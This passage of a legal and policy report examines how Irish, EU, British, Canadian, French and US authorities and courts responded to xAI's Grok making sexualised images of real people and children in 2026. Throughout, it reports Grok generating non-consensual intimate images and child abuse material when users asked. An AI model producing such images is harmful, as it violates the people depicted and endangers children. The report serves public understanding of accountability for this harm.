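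The GDPR places its main duties on whoever decides why and how to use personal data, and more than one party can share that role. X could argue that the user was responsible for choosing the photograph and writing the request, but X let people submit photographs of others and allowed an automated account to publish the results. The argument is even weaker under Articles 25 and 35, which concern what X did before any user typed a request.

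The DPC can examine many pictures that gardaí may be unable to pursue under the 1998 Act or Coco's Law, because the GDPR applies to a photograph of a real person whatever they appear to be wearing, including underwear or a bikini added by Grok. But the GDPR doesn't protect invented people, so a sexual picture of a child who never existed could be outside the DPC's inquiry, even though it may be a serious crime under the 1998 Act.

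GDPR fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, as European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok’s Sexualised AI Deepfakes* noted. That maximum applies to breaches of provisions such as Articles 5 and 6, while the maximum for Articles 25 and 35 is 2%. The DPC must also show its draft decision to other European privacy regulators, who can object, and this process can add months to a large case.

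The DPC has had two other dealings with X that are easy to confuse with this inquiry. In April 2025 it began to examine whether X could lawfully use Europeans' public posts to train Grok (Data Protection Commission, 2025). In November 2026 it asked X to stop training AI models on information about other people that an agent called Grok Bot had gathered. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to a Politico report cited in EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*. Neither matter will determine whether the sexualised images broke the GDPR, but the second shows that the DPC can sometimes get a change quickly, before a final decision.

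### Ofcom and the Information Commissioner in Britain

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later, two weeks before the Commission did. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and to remove any illegal content quickly once they know about it. They must also take proportionate measures to prevent users from encountering priority illegal content, which includes intimate image abuse and CSAM. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order advertisers or payment companies to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it.

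On 14 October Ofcom set aside its assessment of X's duties to protect children from harmful content and narrowed the case to focus on illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It had found that accounts without a completed age check could sometimes see pornography on X, but only under specific conditions not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed the fault immediately. Ofcom made no finding on whether X had met the duties it set aside, and said it could return to them.

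The case still covers child sexual abuse material, which is illegal content whoever sees it. The duties to protect children from harmful content are separate and concern what children see. The narrower case is therefore closer to the original scandal than the wider one was.

Ofcom still listed the case as open in early December and had promised another update before the end of the year. If the regulator has reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before making a final decision.

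The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) covered the October announcement and a separate issue, X's handling of hate and terrorist content. X had met the targets it agreed with Ofcom for reviewing reports of such content faster, but Ofcom remained concerned. The article also mentions a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images when users said the subjects had not consented. That finding closely matches Reuters' tests from soon after the January block, so it is probably not new evidence of how Grok behaved in October.

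Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), announced investigations into X Internet Unlimited Company and xAI on 3 February (ICO, 2026). It plans to examine the legal basis for using people's data, the technical choices behind Grok and the safeguards on it. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ICO said it had not yet formed a view on whether either company had broken the law and would not comment further during the investigation.

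### Canada's finding against X and xAI

On 15 January, Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, started two complaints on his own initiative against xAI and X Corp., the American company that operates X. He published his findings on 11 June.

Dufresne found that the companies had launched Grok's image tool without proper safeguards or enough thought about the harm to people's privacy, according to a news release from the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026). They had broken the requirements on consent and appropriate use in Canada's privacy law for businesses, as Digital Policy Alert's *Canada* summarised. The people in the pictures had not given consent. The appropriate-use requirement limits companies to purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate, so consent buried in terms of service would not have made the practice lawful.

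The companies accepted only some of Dufresne's recommendations, and he concluded that the violation was continuing, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*. He said the safeguards "should've been put in place at the outset". Canada produced the quickest finding of the five regulators, but it has less force than a decision from the DPC or the Commission would have, because Dufresne cannot fine companies under this law.

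Samra, a lawyer at the firm Gowling WLG, read the finding as a warning that AI companies may be held responsible for misuse they could have foreseen. That reading conflicts with xAI's description of Grok as a neutral tool under the user's control. The DPC faces much the same dispute about who was responsible for the pictures, although it applies a different statute and is not bound by a Canadian decision.

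The overview in the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) refers to news reports of "millions of sexually explicit deepfakes" of real people. Surveys of Grok's output had not established that many, so the findings should not be used as evidence of how many such images Grok made.

### The gap around Grok's separate app

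Several of the inquiries focus on Grok inside X, but some of the most explicit material that researchers recovered came from Grok's own website and app.

| Regulator | Company | Covers Grok on X | Covers the separate app and website |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | X | Yes | Probably not |
| DPC | X Internet Unlimited Company | Yes | Probably not |
| Ofcom | X Internet Unlimited Company | Yes | No |
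| ICO | X Internet Unlimited Company and xAI | Yes | Yes |
| Canadian privacy commissioner | X Corp. and xAI | Yes | Probably |

Under British law, Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service for making illegal images. Ofcom (2026) said in February that the Online Safety Act mainly covers services where users share content with one another, search services and pornography providers. The Act generally does not cover a picture that a chatbot makes at a user's private request without searching the internet, unless the picture is pornographic. Even then, the provider's duty is to keep children from seeing it. Ofcom was considering whether to investigate xAI's age checks.

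The DSA creates a similar difficulty, because the Commission's case concerns the functions that X built into its network. Vergnolle's argument about related systems might extend the case slightly, to pictures that people make in the app and post on X, because X arguably has to consider that risk. Pictures that never leave the app are much harder to include.

Privacy law is better suited to the app because it applies to the use of a photograph even if nobody publishes the result. But the DPC's announcement names only X's Dublin company and the functions within the X platform. The DPC might have to widen the inquiry, or open another one into xAI, to examine private pictures made in the app.

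### X's dealings with the Irish government and parliament

Smyth met X's executives on 16 January, two days after the company announced its block. They told her that Grok on X could no longer remove or reduce anyone's clothing, anywhere in the world, according to gov.ie's *Statement following meeting with X regarding AI generated explicit images*. Smyth welcomed the change and asked X to guarantee that it would not bring the function back. Her statement mentions no such guarantee. She also said that concerns remained about the standalone app, which the government would look into, and that she would soon meet X again in person.

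X's other promise, quoted in Decision Marketing's *ICO wades into Grok AI row with data protection probe*, was to "geoblock" the creation of such pictures where they were illegal. Irish law had no clear offence of making one of an adult, so X could have kept this promise without blocking the creation of those pictures in Ireland. The worldwide change X described to Smyth therefore mattered more.

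The Oireachtas media committee invited X to a meeting on 4 February about the regulation of online platforms, but X refused to attend. Martin, the Taoiseach, had said in January that he would contact the company and ask it to attend. Alan Kelly, a Labour TD, called the refusal "disgraceful" and pointed out that Meta, Google and TikTok had agreed to come. TDs lost the chance to ask in public what tests X had carried out before it added the editing button, and whether Irish users could still make the pictures in the app.

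X has defended itself in three ways. Musk said at first that critics wanted "any excuse for censorship". X's representatives later told Smyth about the corrections they had made, and its lawyers challenged the regulator's powers in the Irish High Court. The censorship argument is weak for sexual images of children, which are illegal in Ireland. The corrections are a better defence, but they mainly address whether X is complying now, not why the safeguards were missing in December.

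X has cooperated more with regulators that made specific requests and could fine it than with the media committee, which could only invite it to explain itself. X changed its age checks when Ofcom found a fault, suspended the use of Grok Bot's data after the DPC objected, and offered the Commission remedies after the €120 million fine.

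## March to December 2026: who could be prosecuted, and what became of the cases

At the hearing on 3 March, two TDs pressed Willis on whether gardaí would look beyond the people who had typed the requests. One of them, Paul Murphy, asked whether any of the investigations were into Grok and its management. Willis said gardaí would follow the evidence and "that might first be a user", but how much further they got would depend on what they found and on the platform's cooperation. She said they would take each case as far as they could and then bring it to the DPP. According to RTÉ, she added, "So we're not ruling anything out."

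Willis did not say whether any manager was under investigation. Holmes wrote that the investigations "could lead to prosecutions of senior management", and Willis's answer supports that, but only as a possibility. In January, however, Walsh had told the media committee that any investigation might be into the images people had shared on X rather than into X itself, the Irish Examiner reported.

James Geoghegan asked whether Irish law distinguishes "the enabler of the production" from the producer. Willis replied that investigations had "historically" focused on whoever generated the material. But she said that where a child was involved, there was "ample scope to investigate if somebody is aiding or abetting". She added that someone who knowingly deployed an AI tool capable of producing child sexual abuse material could face investigation, and that the DPP would decide whether to prosecute.

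Willis was describing the threshold for opening a garda investigation, which is far lower than the threshold for a conviction. Most image models can probably produce abuse material if their safeguards fail. Walsh had similarly told the media committee in January that the problem was unlikely to be confined to Grok.

Gardaí also had no earlier case to follow. In January, a senior officer of the cyber crime bureau told the media committee that nobody had taken a case against any social media company (Cox, *No prosecutions against social media companies over child abuse images*). Brian Brennan, a TD at the meeting, said he was "stunned".

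### The user who asked for the picture

The 1998 Act is easiest to apply to users, because section 5 covers both producing a sexually explicit picture of a child and knowingly causing its production. Users also had to write a request, which helps to prove knowledge. For example, a request to undress a girl in a school uniform leaves little doubt about what the user knew.

Whether someone could be prosecuted is less clear if they asked for something mild and Grok returned something far more explicit. In that case, someone who deleted the picture at once has a better defence than someone who saved it or passed it on.

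The prosecutor needs the original photograph, the request, the picture that Grok returned and proof of who was using the account. On X the first three may all be in one public thread, if nobody has deleted it. Proof of identity usually has to come from company records and a seized phone or computer. If the user lives abroad, gardaí may have to hand the case to police in that country, and any prosecution would then happen there.

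An American case shows how much an investigation can depend on what the company reports. NPR's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material expands* describes a lawsuit against xAI by a Wyoming woman known in court as Jane Doe 4. She alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexually explicit images and videos from one photograph of her, taken when she was about 11. According to her complaint, xAI sent NCMEC, the American clearing house, a single tip about her that included none of the images, and withheld the stepfather's IP address even after officials had asked for it several times. Police eventually found him anyway and charged him, but he died two days later.

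xAI did not respond to NPR's request for comment, and no court has tested these claims. But the incomplete report, at least, would not be unusual. NCMEC wrote in March that many companies send reports without enough information to act on, because American law did not require it. Most of the Garda's referrals come through NCMEC, so some of the 244 could have the same fault. The Wyoming case is also an extreme example of why referrals are a poor guide to the number of images: one tip stood for about 7,000.

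### The company that supplied the tool

Section 5 also applies to anyone who knowingly "facilitates" production. Daly (2026) explained in the Law Society Gazette article *Bad robot* how this could apply to a company. The article quoted Conor O'Mahony, a former government rapporteur on child protection, who had pointed out the facilitation offence in early January.

In *The Abuse Factory*, McGarr (2026), an Irish solicitor, argued that X Internet Unlimited Company was running a "factory" for abuse images from an office in Dublin, and that gardaí could find the address in the companies register. Two campaign groups, Digital Rights Ireland and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, had asked the Garda Commissioner to investigate the company under the 1998 Act. McGarr wrote that the groups had received an acknowledgement and that he knew of no further action.

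McGarr is right that the Act can apply to a company, but his figures are weaker. He wrote that the company was generating about six thousand "child sex abuse and sexual harassment images" an hour, which is close to Genevieve Oh's count of 6,700. Oh's count included images of adults, while a section 5 charge would need images that meet the definition of child pornography.

A prosecutor could also rely on the general law on accomplices. Under the Criminal Law Act 1997, a person who aids or abets a serious offence can receive the same punishment as the person who commits it. This adds little to section 5, because an accomplice also has to know what kind of crime they are helping with.

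A case against the company would probably depend on what it knew. Showing that X or xAI knew Grok *could* make abuse images would not be enough. But a court could not reasonably demand proof that an employee had seen each picture, because Grok answered requests automatically and no software supplier could ever be guilty under that test. A court might settle on a standard between the two, such as proof that the people in charge knew users were using Grok to make abuse images and kept it running anyway.

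If that is the test, the best period for a prosecution is probably the eleven days or so from 3 January 2026. For most of 2025 a prosecutor could point only to warnings, such as the letter of August 2025, and those were mainly about undressing people in general. By 3 January Musk was writing publicly about people who used Grok to make illegal content, so people inside the company knew of the risk. The Grok account still took requests from paying users until the middle of the month.

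X would have arguments in its defence even for that period. It had restricted the tool on 9 January, it said that it removed illegal content, and Musk denied on 14 January that he knew of any naked images of children. X's officials accepted on 16 January that some content had broken Irish law, but they did not concede that anyone had known about it at the time.

Prosecutors would also have to decide which company to charge. xAI built the model in the United States, while X Internet Unlimited Company runs the network in Europe. To prove what a company knew, courts generally look at what was known by someone senior enough to count as the company. If the person who approved the editing button worked for xAI in America, their knowledge may not count against the Dublin company. Daly's description of Grok as a feature of X, offered as part of the service, would help a prosecutor, but it doesn't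 show who in Dublin knew what.

The evidence against the company would be in launch approvals, test results, complaint logs and internal messages about filters. Gardaí could ask a judge for a warrant to search an office in Dublin, but they would need American help to reach records or staff in the United States. The regulators may already hold some of these documents, but prosecutors can't always use material a company was forced to hand over. If prosecutors won, the court could only fine the company.

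### Senior managers

Under section 9 of the 1998 Act, if a company commits an offence under the Act, a director or other officer may also be guilty if they consented to or connived at the offence, or if it is attributable to their neglect.

This rule covers managers who consented to the crime, meaning they knew and agreed, and those who connived in it, meaning they knew and looked away. It also covers neglect, so a manager who did not know about the crime can still be guilty if they failed to do something their job required. For example, an executive responsible for child safety who never asked for any tests before the editing button went live could be at risk of prosecution.

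But the prosecutor must first prove that the company committed an offence, despite the difficulty of proving what it knew, because a manager's neglect is not enough on its own. The manager must also have been an officer of that company. Musk's control of the business as a whole does not automatically make him an officer of X Internet Unlimited Company. A prosecutor could instead charge a manager directly with facilitating production, or as an accomplice, but would then have to prove the manager's own knowledge.

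Managers in the United States would be hard to bring before an Irish court. They don't have to travel to Dublin for an interview, and Ireland would have to request their extradition. Extradition normally requires the conduct to be a serious crime in both countries, and American lawyers would surely dispute whether supplying an image tool meets that test. A manager who lives in Ireland would be much easier to prosecute, but may have had little say over what images Grok would produce.

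### Whether EU law protects X as a host

X would probably also invoke the EU's protection for hosts. Under Article 6 of the DSA, a company that stores information for its users is not liable for illegal content if it does not actually know about the content, or removes it quickly once it does. A user's report can be enough to give the company that knowledge if the content is obviously illegal. The protection applies in both criminal and civil cases.

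The protection clearly applies when someone makes an abuse image with another company's app and uploads it to X, but it is less clear whether it covers an image that Grok makes and posts there. Daly thought that a platform that supplies the tool for making illegal content raises new questions about "actual knowledge", including whether the platform has to monitor what the tool produces.

The protection covers information that a user *provides*. When Grok undresses a child, the user provides a photograph of a clothed child, but the model generates the body, which is the illegal part. The Grok account then publishes the result. X could argue that the user provides everything that matters, because Grok does nothing until somebody picks a photograph and types a request. Platforms have offered photo filters for years without being considered the creators of users' selfies, but a filter changes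 the colours of a picture the user already has.

The EU's Court of Justice has also limited the protection to hosts that stay fairly neutral. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), it held that eBay could lose the protection for listings it had helped sellers present or promote. Making a picture, as Grok does, is a much more active role than helping with a listing.

X might also argue that xAI ran the Grok account and was therefore a user whose posts X hosted. But Article 6 does not protect a host when the user acts under its authority or control. X and xAI belonged to the same group, so the outcome would depend on who actually controlled the account.

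The Article 6 protection probably does not cover pictures posted by the Grok account, though no Irish court seems to have decided the point. It probably does protect X, as a host, when a user makes a picture in the separate app and uploads it from their own account. Even then, it protects X only for storing the picture. A charge of facilitating production would be about supplying the tool, which Article 6 does not address.

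If X loses the protection, the prosecutor still has to prove the crime, but the same evidence may be relevant to both. If a victim reported a clearly illegal picture, an employee read the report, and X left the picture up for a week, X would lose the protection. Those facts would also be strong evidence that X knowingly published the picture.

### The criminal investigation in France

French prosecutors have gone further against X than gardaí are publicly known to have. French ministers called Grok's images "manifestly illegal" and reported them to prosecutors on 2 January. On 3 February the Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit searched X's offices in the city with Europol.

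The French investigation, however, had begun before the ministers' report. It started with complaints that X had abused its algorithms and extracted data fraudulently, and prosecutors later widened it to Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes. Although the search came a month after the ministers' report, its results may therefore concern the older allegations.

Prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, the former chief executive of X, to a hearing on 20 April, and called other staff as witnesses. Yaccarino had left in July 2025, months before the surge, so prosecutors presumably wanted to ask her about earlier events. Musk did not attend. The prosecutor's office told the BBC that his absence was "not an obstacle to continuing the investigation".

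The French case shows that police can search a local office of X without waiting for the company to cooperate. Gardaí could do the same in Dublin if they persuaded a judge that they had grounds, and they might find more, because the Dublin office is X's European headquarters. Musk ignored a summons from French prosecutors even after they had searched his company's offices, so an invitation from gardaí would be unlikely to bring him to Ireland. French courts can also try people in their absence, which Irish courts rarely do in serious cases.

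### Civil suits in the United States

In the United States, people who appear in the images have sued xAI. They need to show only that their claims are more likely true than not, and they are mostly asking for money and changes to Grok. Most rulings so far have been about where the cases should be heard and whether the plaintiffs can stay anonymous.

The central dispute will probably be over Section 230, a US federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, described the Tennessee teenagers' suit as a possible test of that law. The argument is close to the European one, because Section 230 covers content that comes from somebody else.

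A ruling against Meta in March may help the plaintiffs. Investors had sued over advertisements on its network for a fraudulent share scheme. *AI Tools May 'Disrobe' Meta Of Section 230 Shield, Judge Says* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the judge found a factual dispute over whether Meta's own AI tools had "materially contributed" to the advertisements. The judge did not decide that Meta was liable. But if helping with someone else's advertisement can put a company's Section 230 protection in doubt, generating an entire image should put it in greater doubt.

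Three Tennessee teenagers, two of them still minors, sued two xAI companies in California on 16 March (*Class Action Complaint*, 2026). According to *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (Huo, 2026), they alleged that someone had used another app, powered by xAI's model, to make sexually explicit images and videos of them. They did not allege that anyone had asked Grok for the pictures on X.

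Jane Doe 4 and a woman in Wisconsin joined the suit in July, and their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser accused xAI of obstructing a police investigation. The five plaintiffs accuse the companies of negligence, defective design, creating a public nuisance, producing child sexual abuse material and benefiting from sex trafficking.

They also added a second defendant, Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion image generator. They now allege that the app used against the three teenagers relied on Stability AI's tools. That could make it harder to prove how far xAI's model was to blame for those pictures. Jane Doe 4's claim is more direct, because she alleges her stepfather used Grok itself.

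xAI also had more control over how people used its model than Stability AI did. It runs Grok on its own computers, so it could check every request. Stability AI releases models that people can download and alter, and it generally can't see their requests. The plaintiffs argue that Stability AI could still have made its newer models unable to produce such images. Neither company answered NPR's questions.

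Another class action, in San José, dates from January. Three of its four plaintiffs posted ordinary photographs of themselves on X in the first days of the year and then found that Grok had altered them. One, from Ohio, counted at least six altered pictures in two days. The fourth, who is not said to use X, alleges that her father, whom police had arrested over child sexual abuse material, used Grok to alter pictures of her as a minor.

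xAI wants to move the case to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. Its defence so far is about X's terms of service, which have sent lawsuits to northern Texas since November 2024. xAI said the three X users had clicked "Got it" on a notice about the terms and kept using their accounts. Their lawyers replied that xAI had no screenshot of what they had seen, and that one of them had joined in 2009, under terms that did not bind users to later changes. The argument looks weakest for the fourth plaintiff, who may never have agreed to any terms.

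xAI also asked the judge, Casey Pitts, to pause the suit while related criminal proceedings continue. KQED does not identify those proceedings, but they probably include the case against the father. On 30 July Pitts let the plaintiffs keep their names secret because their fear of retaliation was reasonable, as Kim (2026), in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*, reported. He had not yet ruled on the move or the pause, and no later decision seems to have been reported.

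xAI has done better in New York. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued there in January over sexualised pictures of her. A federal judge ordered the case to Texas and in July refused to delay the move while she challenged it in a higher court, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026).

The woman whose allegations Robins-Early reported in September filed her suit in California on 26 August. NCMEC first identified her as a victim in the early 2000s, and pictures of her abuse have circulated online for nearly two decades. She alleges that Grok used them to make new images, which the Canadian Centre for Child Protection identified, according to The Star's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026).

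She is suing under Masha's Law, which lets victims of federal child pornography offences recover at least $150,000 per violation. Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026) put the possible class at thousands of people. If a thousand of them each proved one violation, xAI would owe at least $150 million. She also wants the court to order the company to destroy any illegal material it holds.

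xAI's defence depends largely on how Grok came to use the pictures. If a user uploaded one, xAI can blame the user, as it does in its other cases. If xAI trained Grok on them, the company itself would have held abuse images before any user entered a prompt, and calling Grok a "neutral tool" would not answer the claim. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, did not immediately comment, and no ruling on the claim seems to have been reported.

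None of these cases binds an Irish court. They could still help gardaí by making public internal documents about what xAI knew and when, although American judges often keep such documents sealed.

### What is known of the Irish cases

In early December 2026, the latest public count was still the 244 referrals that Willis announced on 3 March. No arrest, file to the DPP, charge or conviction in Ireland seems to have been publicly linked to them. The Garda has not publicly confirmed an investigation into X, xAI or any of their managers.

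Gardaí may still have acted on the referrals. Walsh had said that even a very quick prosecution could take months, and most of these cases would take longer if the records were abroad. Gardaí don't normally announce that they have sent a file to the DPP, and the DPP doesn't either. Some referrals may have ended without a court case, with a finding that the picture was legal, a visit to a teenager's family or a message to a foreign police force.

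A prosecution could also have happened without anyone connecting it to Grok. The charge would be producing or possessing child pornography under the 1998 Act, which would not have to name the software. If the accused was a classmate of the victim, reporters could not identify either of them and might have little to write about.

A minister could clear up much of this in a written answer to a TD by saying how many referrals gardaí had assessed as criminal, how many suspects they had identified and how many files they had sent to the DPP. Charges could still come much later, because Irish law sets no general time limit for prosecuting serious offences such as those in section 5.

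## February to December 2026: proposals and new laws on AI tools that make such images

On 2 December 2026 an EU ban began to apply to AI systems that make sexual images of children, or of identifiable people who have not consented. For most of the year before that, Irish lawmakers had been weighing whether to punish people for an image once it exists, as the 1998 Act and Coco's Law do, or to restrict the tools able to make it.

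A law about images is easier to apply than one about tools, because a court can look at a picture and decide whether it meets a definition. But gardaí can't use it until someone finds the picture, whereas a law about tools could apply before there is a victim. Software that can make fake nude images of a stranger may also retouch wedding photographs, so lawmakers have to define the prohibited tools without banning ordinary image editors.

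### The hotline's case for an offence about tools

The Irish Internet Hotline argued for restricting tools that make abuse images when the Oireachtas AI committee examined the government's outline of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill. It was mainly concerned about models that people run on their own computers, such as Stable Diffusion and Flux, rather than services like Grok. A user can customise one of these local models with a LoRA, a small add-on file that adapts it to a particular subject or style, and then make abuse images at home. No company sees the request, and the hotline's analysts are unlikely to get a report.

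Someone who does this commits an offence under the 1998 Act as soon as the first illegal picture exists. But if gardaí seize a laptop that holds a model trained for the purpose and no pictures, it is unclear what they could charge the owner with. The hotline asked lawmakers to consider making it a crime to knowingly possess such a system, to distribute it, or to deliberately train or modify a model so that it can produce CSAM.

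The hotline wanted to carry over two protections from the 1998 Act, one for people who hold material to prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, and one for researchers working under controlled conditions. The research protection may be too narrow for AI, because in the 1998 Act it is a defence for possessing images, and someone who tests a model's safeguards may cause the model to make a new one. Unless the Oireachtas extended the defence to production, a tester could commit an offence if the safeguards failed.

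Defining the banned systems is harder. The Irish Internet Hotline recommended a ban on possessing, creating or distributing AI tools "capable of generating" CSAM, but it also accepted in its submission that every generative AI engine can be trained to produce it. Taken literally, the ban would cover an illustrator with Stable Diffusion on a laptop. Requiring proof that the user knew what the tool could generate would not help much, since many illustrators know that other people have misused these models.

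The hotline answered that the law should distinguish general-purpose AI from "systems whose foreseeable capability includes CSAM generation". This does not solve the problem, because anyone can foresee that Stable Diffusion has that capability. Another phrase in the submission, "configured or trained to produce CSAM", works better because it covers a model trained on sexual pictures of children but not an unmodified general model. Prosecutors could use the training files, the name of an add-on or the owner's messages as evidence.

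The British government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* describes a similarly limited ban, which covers AI models "optimised" to produce CSAM but not every model that can produce it.

For large commercial models, the hotline relied on legitimate companies' safeguards and on regulators to act if those failed. Grok was such a model, and its safeguards let plain requests through. An offence narrow enough to exclude the illustrator would therefore probably have excluded xAI too.

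### Coimisiún na Meán's evidence

On 24 February, Jeremy Godfrey of Coimisiún na Meán told the AI committee that lawmakers might usefully ban, as "a prohibited practice", the deployment of any AI system able to produce CSAM, or intimate images of real people without their consent, the Law Society of Ireland reported. He also suggested that more chatbots and generative tools should count as "high-risk systems", which have to meet extra requirements.

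Both terms come from the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, so the Oireachtas could not have made these changes by itself. Without a qualifier, the word "capable" in Godfrey's first suggestion would cover nearly every image editor on the market.

The EU adopted something close to that first suggestion in July, with a more careful test. The same package of amendments went the other way on high-risk systems by postponing the obligations for them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the text.

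### The Irish bills

Ministers had talked in January about strengthening Coco's Law, and Harris had promised to bring proposals to Cabinet within weeks. By early December the government seems not to have published a bill to amend the law, and the bills that did appear came from the opposition.

| Measure | Main change | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Labour bill, January | Offences of generating intimate images with AI and of facilitating it | Announced 22 January |
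| Sinn Féin bill (No. 8 of 2026) | Ban on creating the images; longer time limit for prosecution | Went on to its next stage after a Dáil debate |
| Labour bill, October | Prison for social media bosses who allow the images | Reported 30 October |
| Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 | Irish enforcement of the EU's AI Act | In operation since 31 July |

Labour's January bill would make it a crime to generate intimate images with AI, and for publishers to "encourage, facilitate or allow" this, according to the Labour Party's *Labour Bill would criminalise AI-generated sexual abuse imagery* (2026). "Allow" is much broader than the 1998 Act's "knowingly facilitates". If applied to pictures that users make elsewhere and upload, it would probably conflict with the EU rule that protects hosts who don't know about illegal content.

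Sinn Féin's bill, the *Harassment, Harmful Communications and Related Offences (Amendment) Bill 2026* (Oireachtas, 2026), focuses on the person who makes the image and would prohibit "the creation of non-consensual intimate or harmful imagery". Depending on how the bill defines "harmful", the ban might include bikini pictures that Coco's Law does not clearly cover. The bill would also extend the two-year limit for starting summary cases under section 3 of Coco's Law.

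The Dáil debated this bill as a way to "close a loophole", Holmes reported in *Proposed changes to Coco's Law aim to close AI 'loophole'*. It won wide cross-party support and went forward for further consideration, according to Echo Live's *Cork TD says Coco's Law amendment will show 'zero tolerance'*. No later stage seems to have been reported. Opposition bills in Ireland often stall at this stage, and few become law unless the government adopts them.

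Labour returned to the subject in the autumn with a bill that would jail social media executives for up to seven years if they allow AI sex abuse images on their platforms, according to Burne (2026), in *Labour Bill seeks to criminalise social media bosses*. The more serious sharing offence in Coco's Law has the same maximum sentence. On 18 November the opposition was still pressing the government in the Dáil, where one speaker warned of "a very dystopian world", according to Finnerty (2026), in *Government must rein in Big Tech and AI, Dáil hears*.

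The government's own bill moved much faster. The government published the outline in February (Matheson, *Irish Government publishes the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, 2026) and the full bill on 19 June. The bill had 139 sections (Oireachtas Library & Research Service, *Bill Digest*, 2026). President Catherine Connolly signed it on 21 July. Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026) reports that the Oireachtas passed no amendments, so nothing the hotline or anyone else proposed after 19 June changed the text. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026* (2026) brought the Act into operation on 31 July, except for two paragraphs of one definition.

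The Act provides for the enforcement of the EU's rules in Ireland and does not appear to include the hotline's offence. It creates the AI Office of Ireland, an independent body whose first chief executive is Paul Byrne, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026).

### The EU ban and whom it binds

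Irish ministers had agreed in January to seek an EU-wide ban. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, introduced one through two additions to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists the uses of AI that the EU prohibits. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, and companies had until 2 December to comply. The ban took effect that day, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms.

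The first addition bans "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or showing that person in "sexually explicit activities" (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The ban does not apply if the person's consent is "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". The second addition applies the same ban to child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent, and uses the definition in the EU's 2011 directive on child abuse.

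Explanatory passages at the start of the European Union's regulation narrow the first addition. They define intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area and anus, and buttocks or female breasts if exposed. The ban does not cover partly nude pictures that show neither these parts nor sexual activity. A picture showing a real woman on the moon would still count as realistic if her body looked real, but a cartoon would not.

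The ban binds two groups. Providers, the companies that develop a system and offer it under their own name, break it in either of two situations:

- They intend the system to make the prohibited material.
- The system's making such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", and they have no reasonable and adequate safeguards against it.

The other group, deployers, are those who use a system under their own authority. They break the ban only if they use it for the purpose of making the material. But the AI Act's definition of a deployer has always excluded people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The ban on use therefore probably does not cover a teenager who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photograph, or most people who typed requests to Grok.

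In Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI 'nudifier' apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*, Michael McNamara, the Irish MEP who steered the amendments through the European Parliament, said the ban covers systems "designed to create or manipulate intimate images". That describes only the first of the two situations for providers. The second matters more for Grok because xAI sells it as a general chatbot.

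A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The DSA's maximum is 6%. The regulation still lets prosecutors bring criminal charges over the same conduct, as long as nobody receives two criminal punishments for it.

### Which safeguards take a general tool outside the ban

The EU regulation avoids Godfrey's "capable" test by basing compliance on what providers have done to control a model's results. It expressly leaves them free to develop the model's technical capabilities. Its examples of safeguards include removing material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and generated images, restricting what users may do, detecting abuse, and acting on complaints.

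A provider does not need all of these. The safeguards have to be reasonable for the particular system, match the state of the art, and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. They also have to withstand foreseeable tricks that need no significant technical changes, such as rewording a request. If users get around them anyway, the provider has to correct the fault once it notices or is told about it. A provider that complied at launch can therefore break the ban later by ignoring complaints.

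The state-of-the-art standard lets a regulator compare competing products. In Reuters' tests in January, three rival companies' systems refused requests that Grok carried out, which would weaken a provider's claim that nothing better was available. Under the standard, the required protection should also rise as filters improve.

A company that intends its tool to make intimate pictures of real people needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. A box that the user ticks would hardly be enough, because the user may not be the person in the picture.

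Open models are harder to control because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Under the regulation, which corrections are reasonable depends partly on how a provider releases its system. The Irish Internet Hotline complained in its submission that the European Parliament's draft did not specifically prohibit tools for making CSAM. The final text prohibits offering and using such tools, but it does not make simply possessing a model an offence, so much of the gap that worried the hotline remains.

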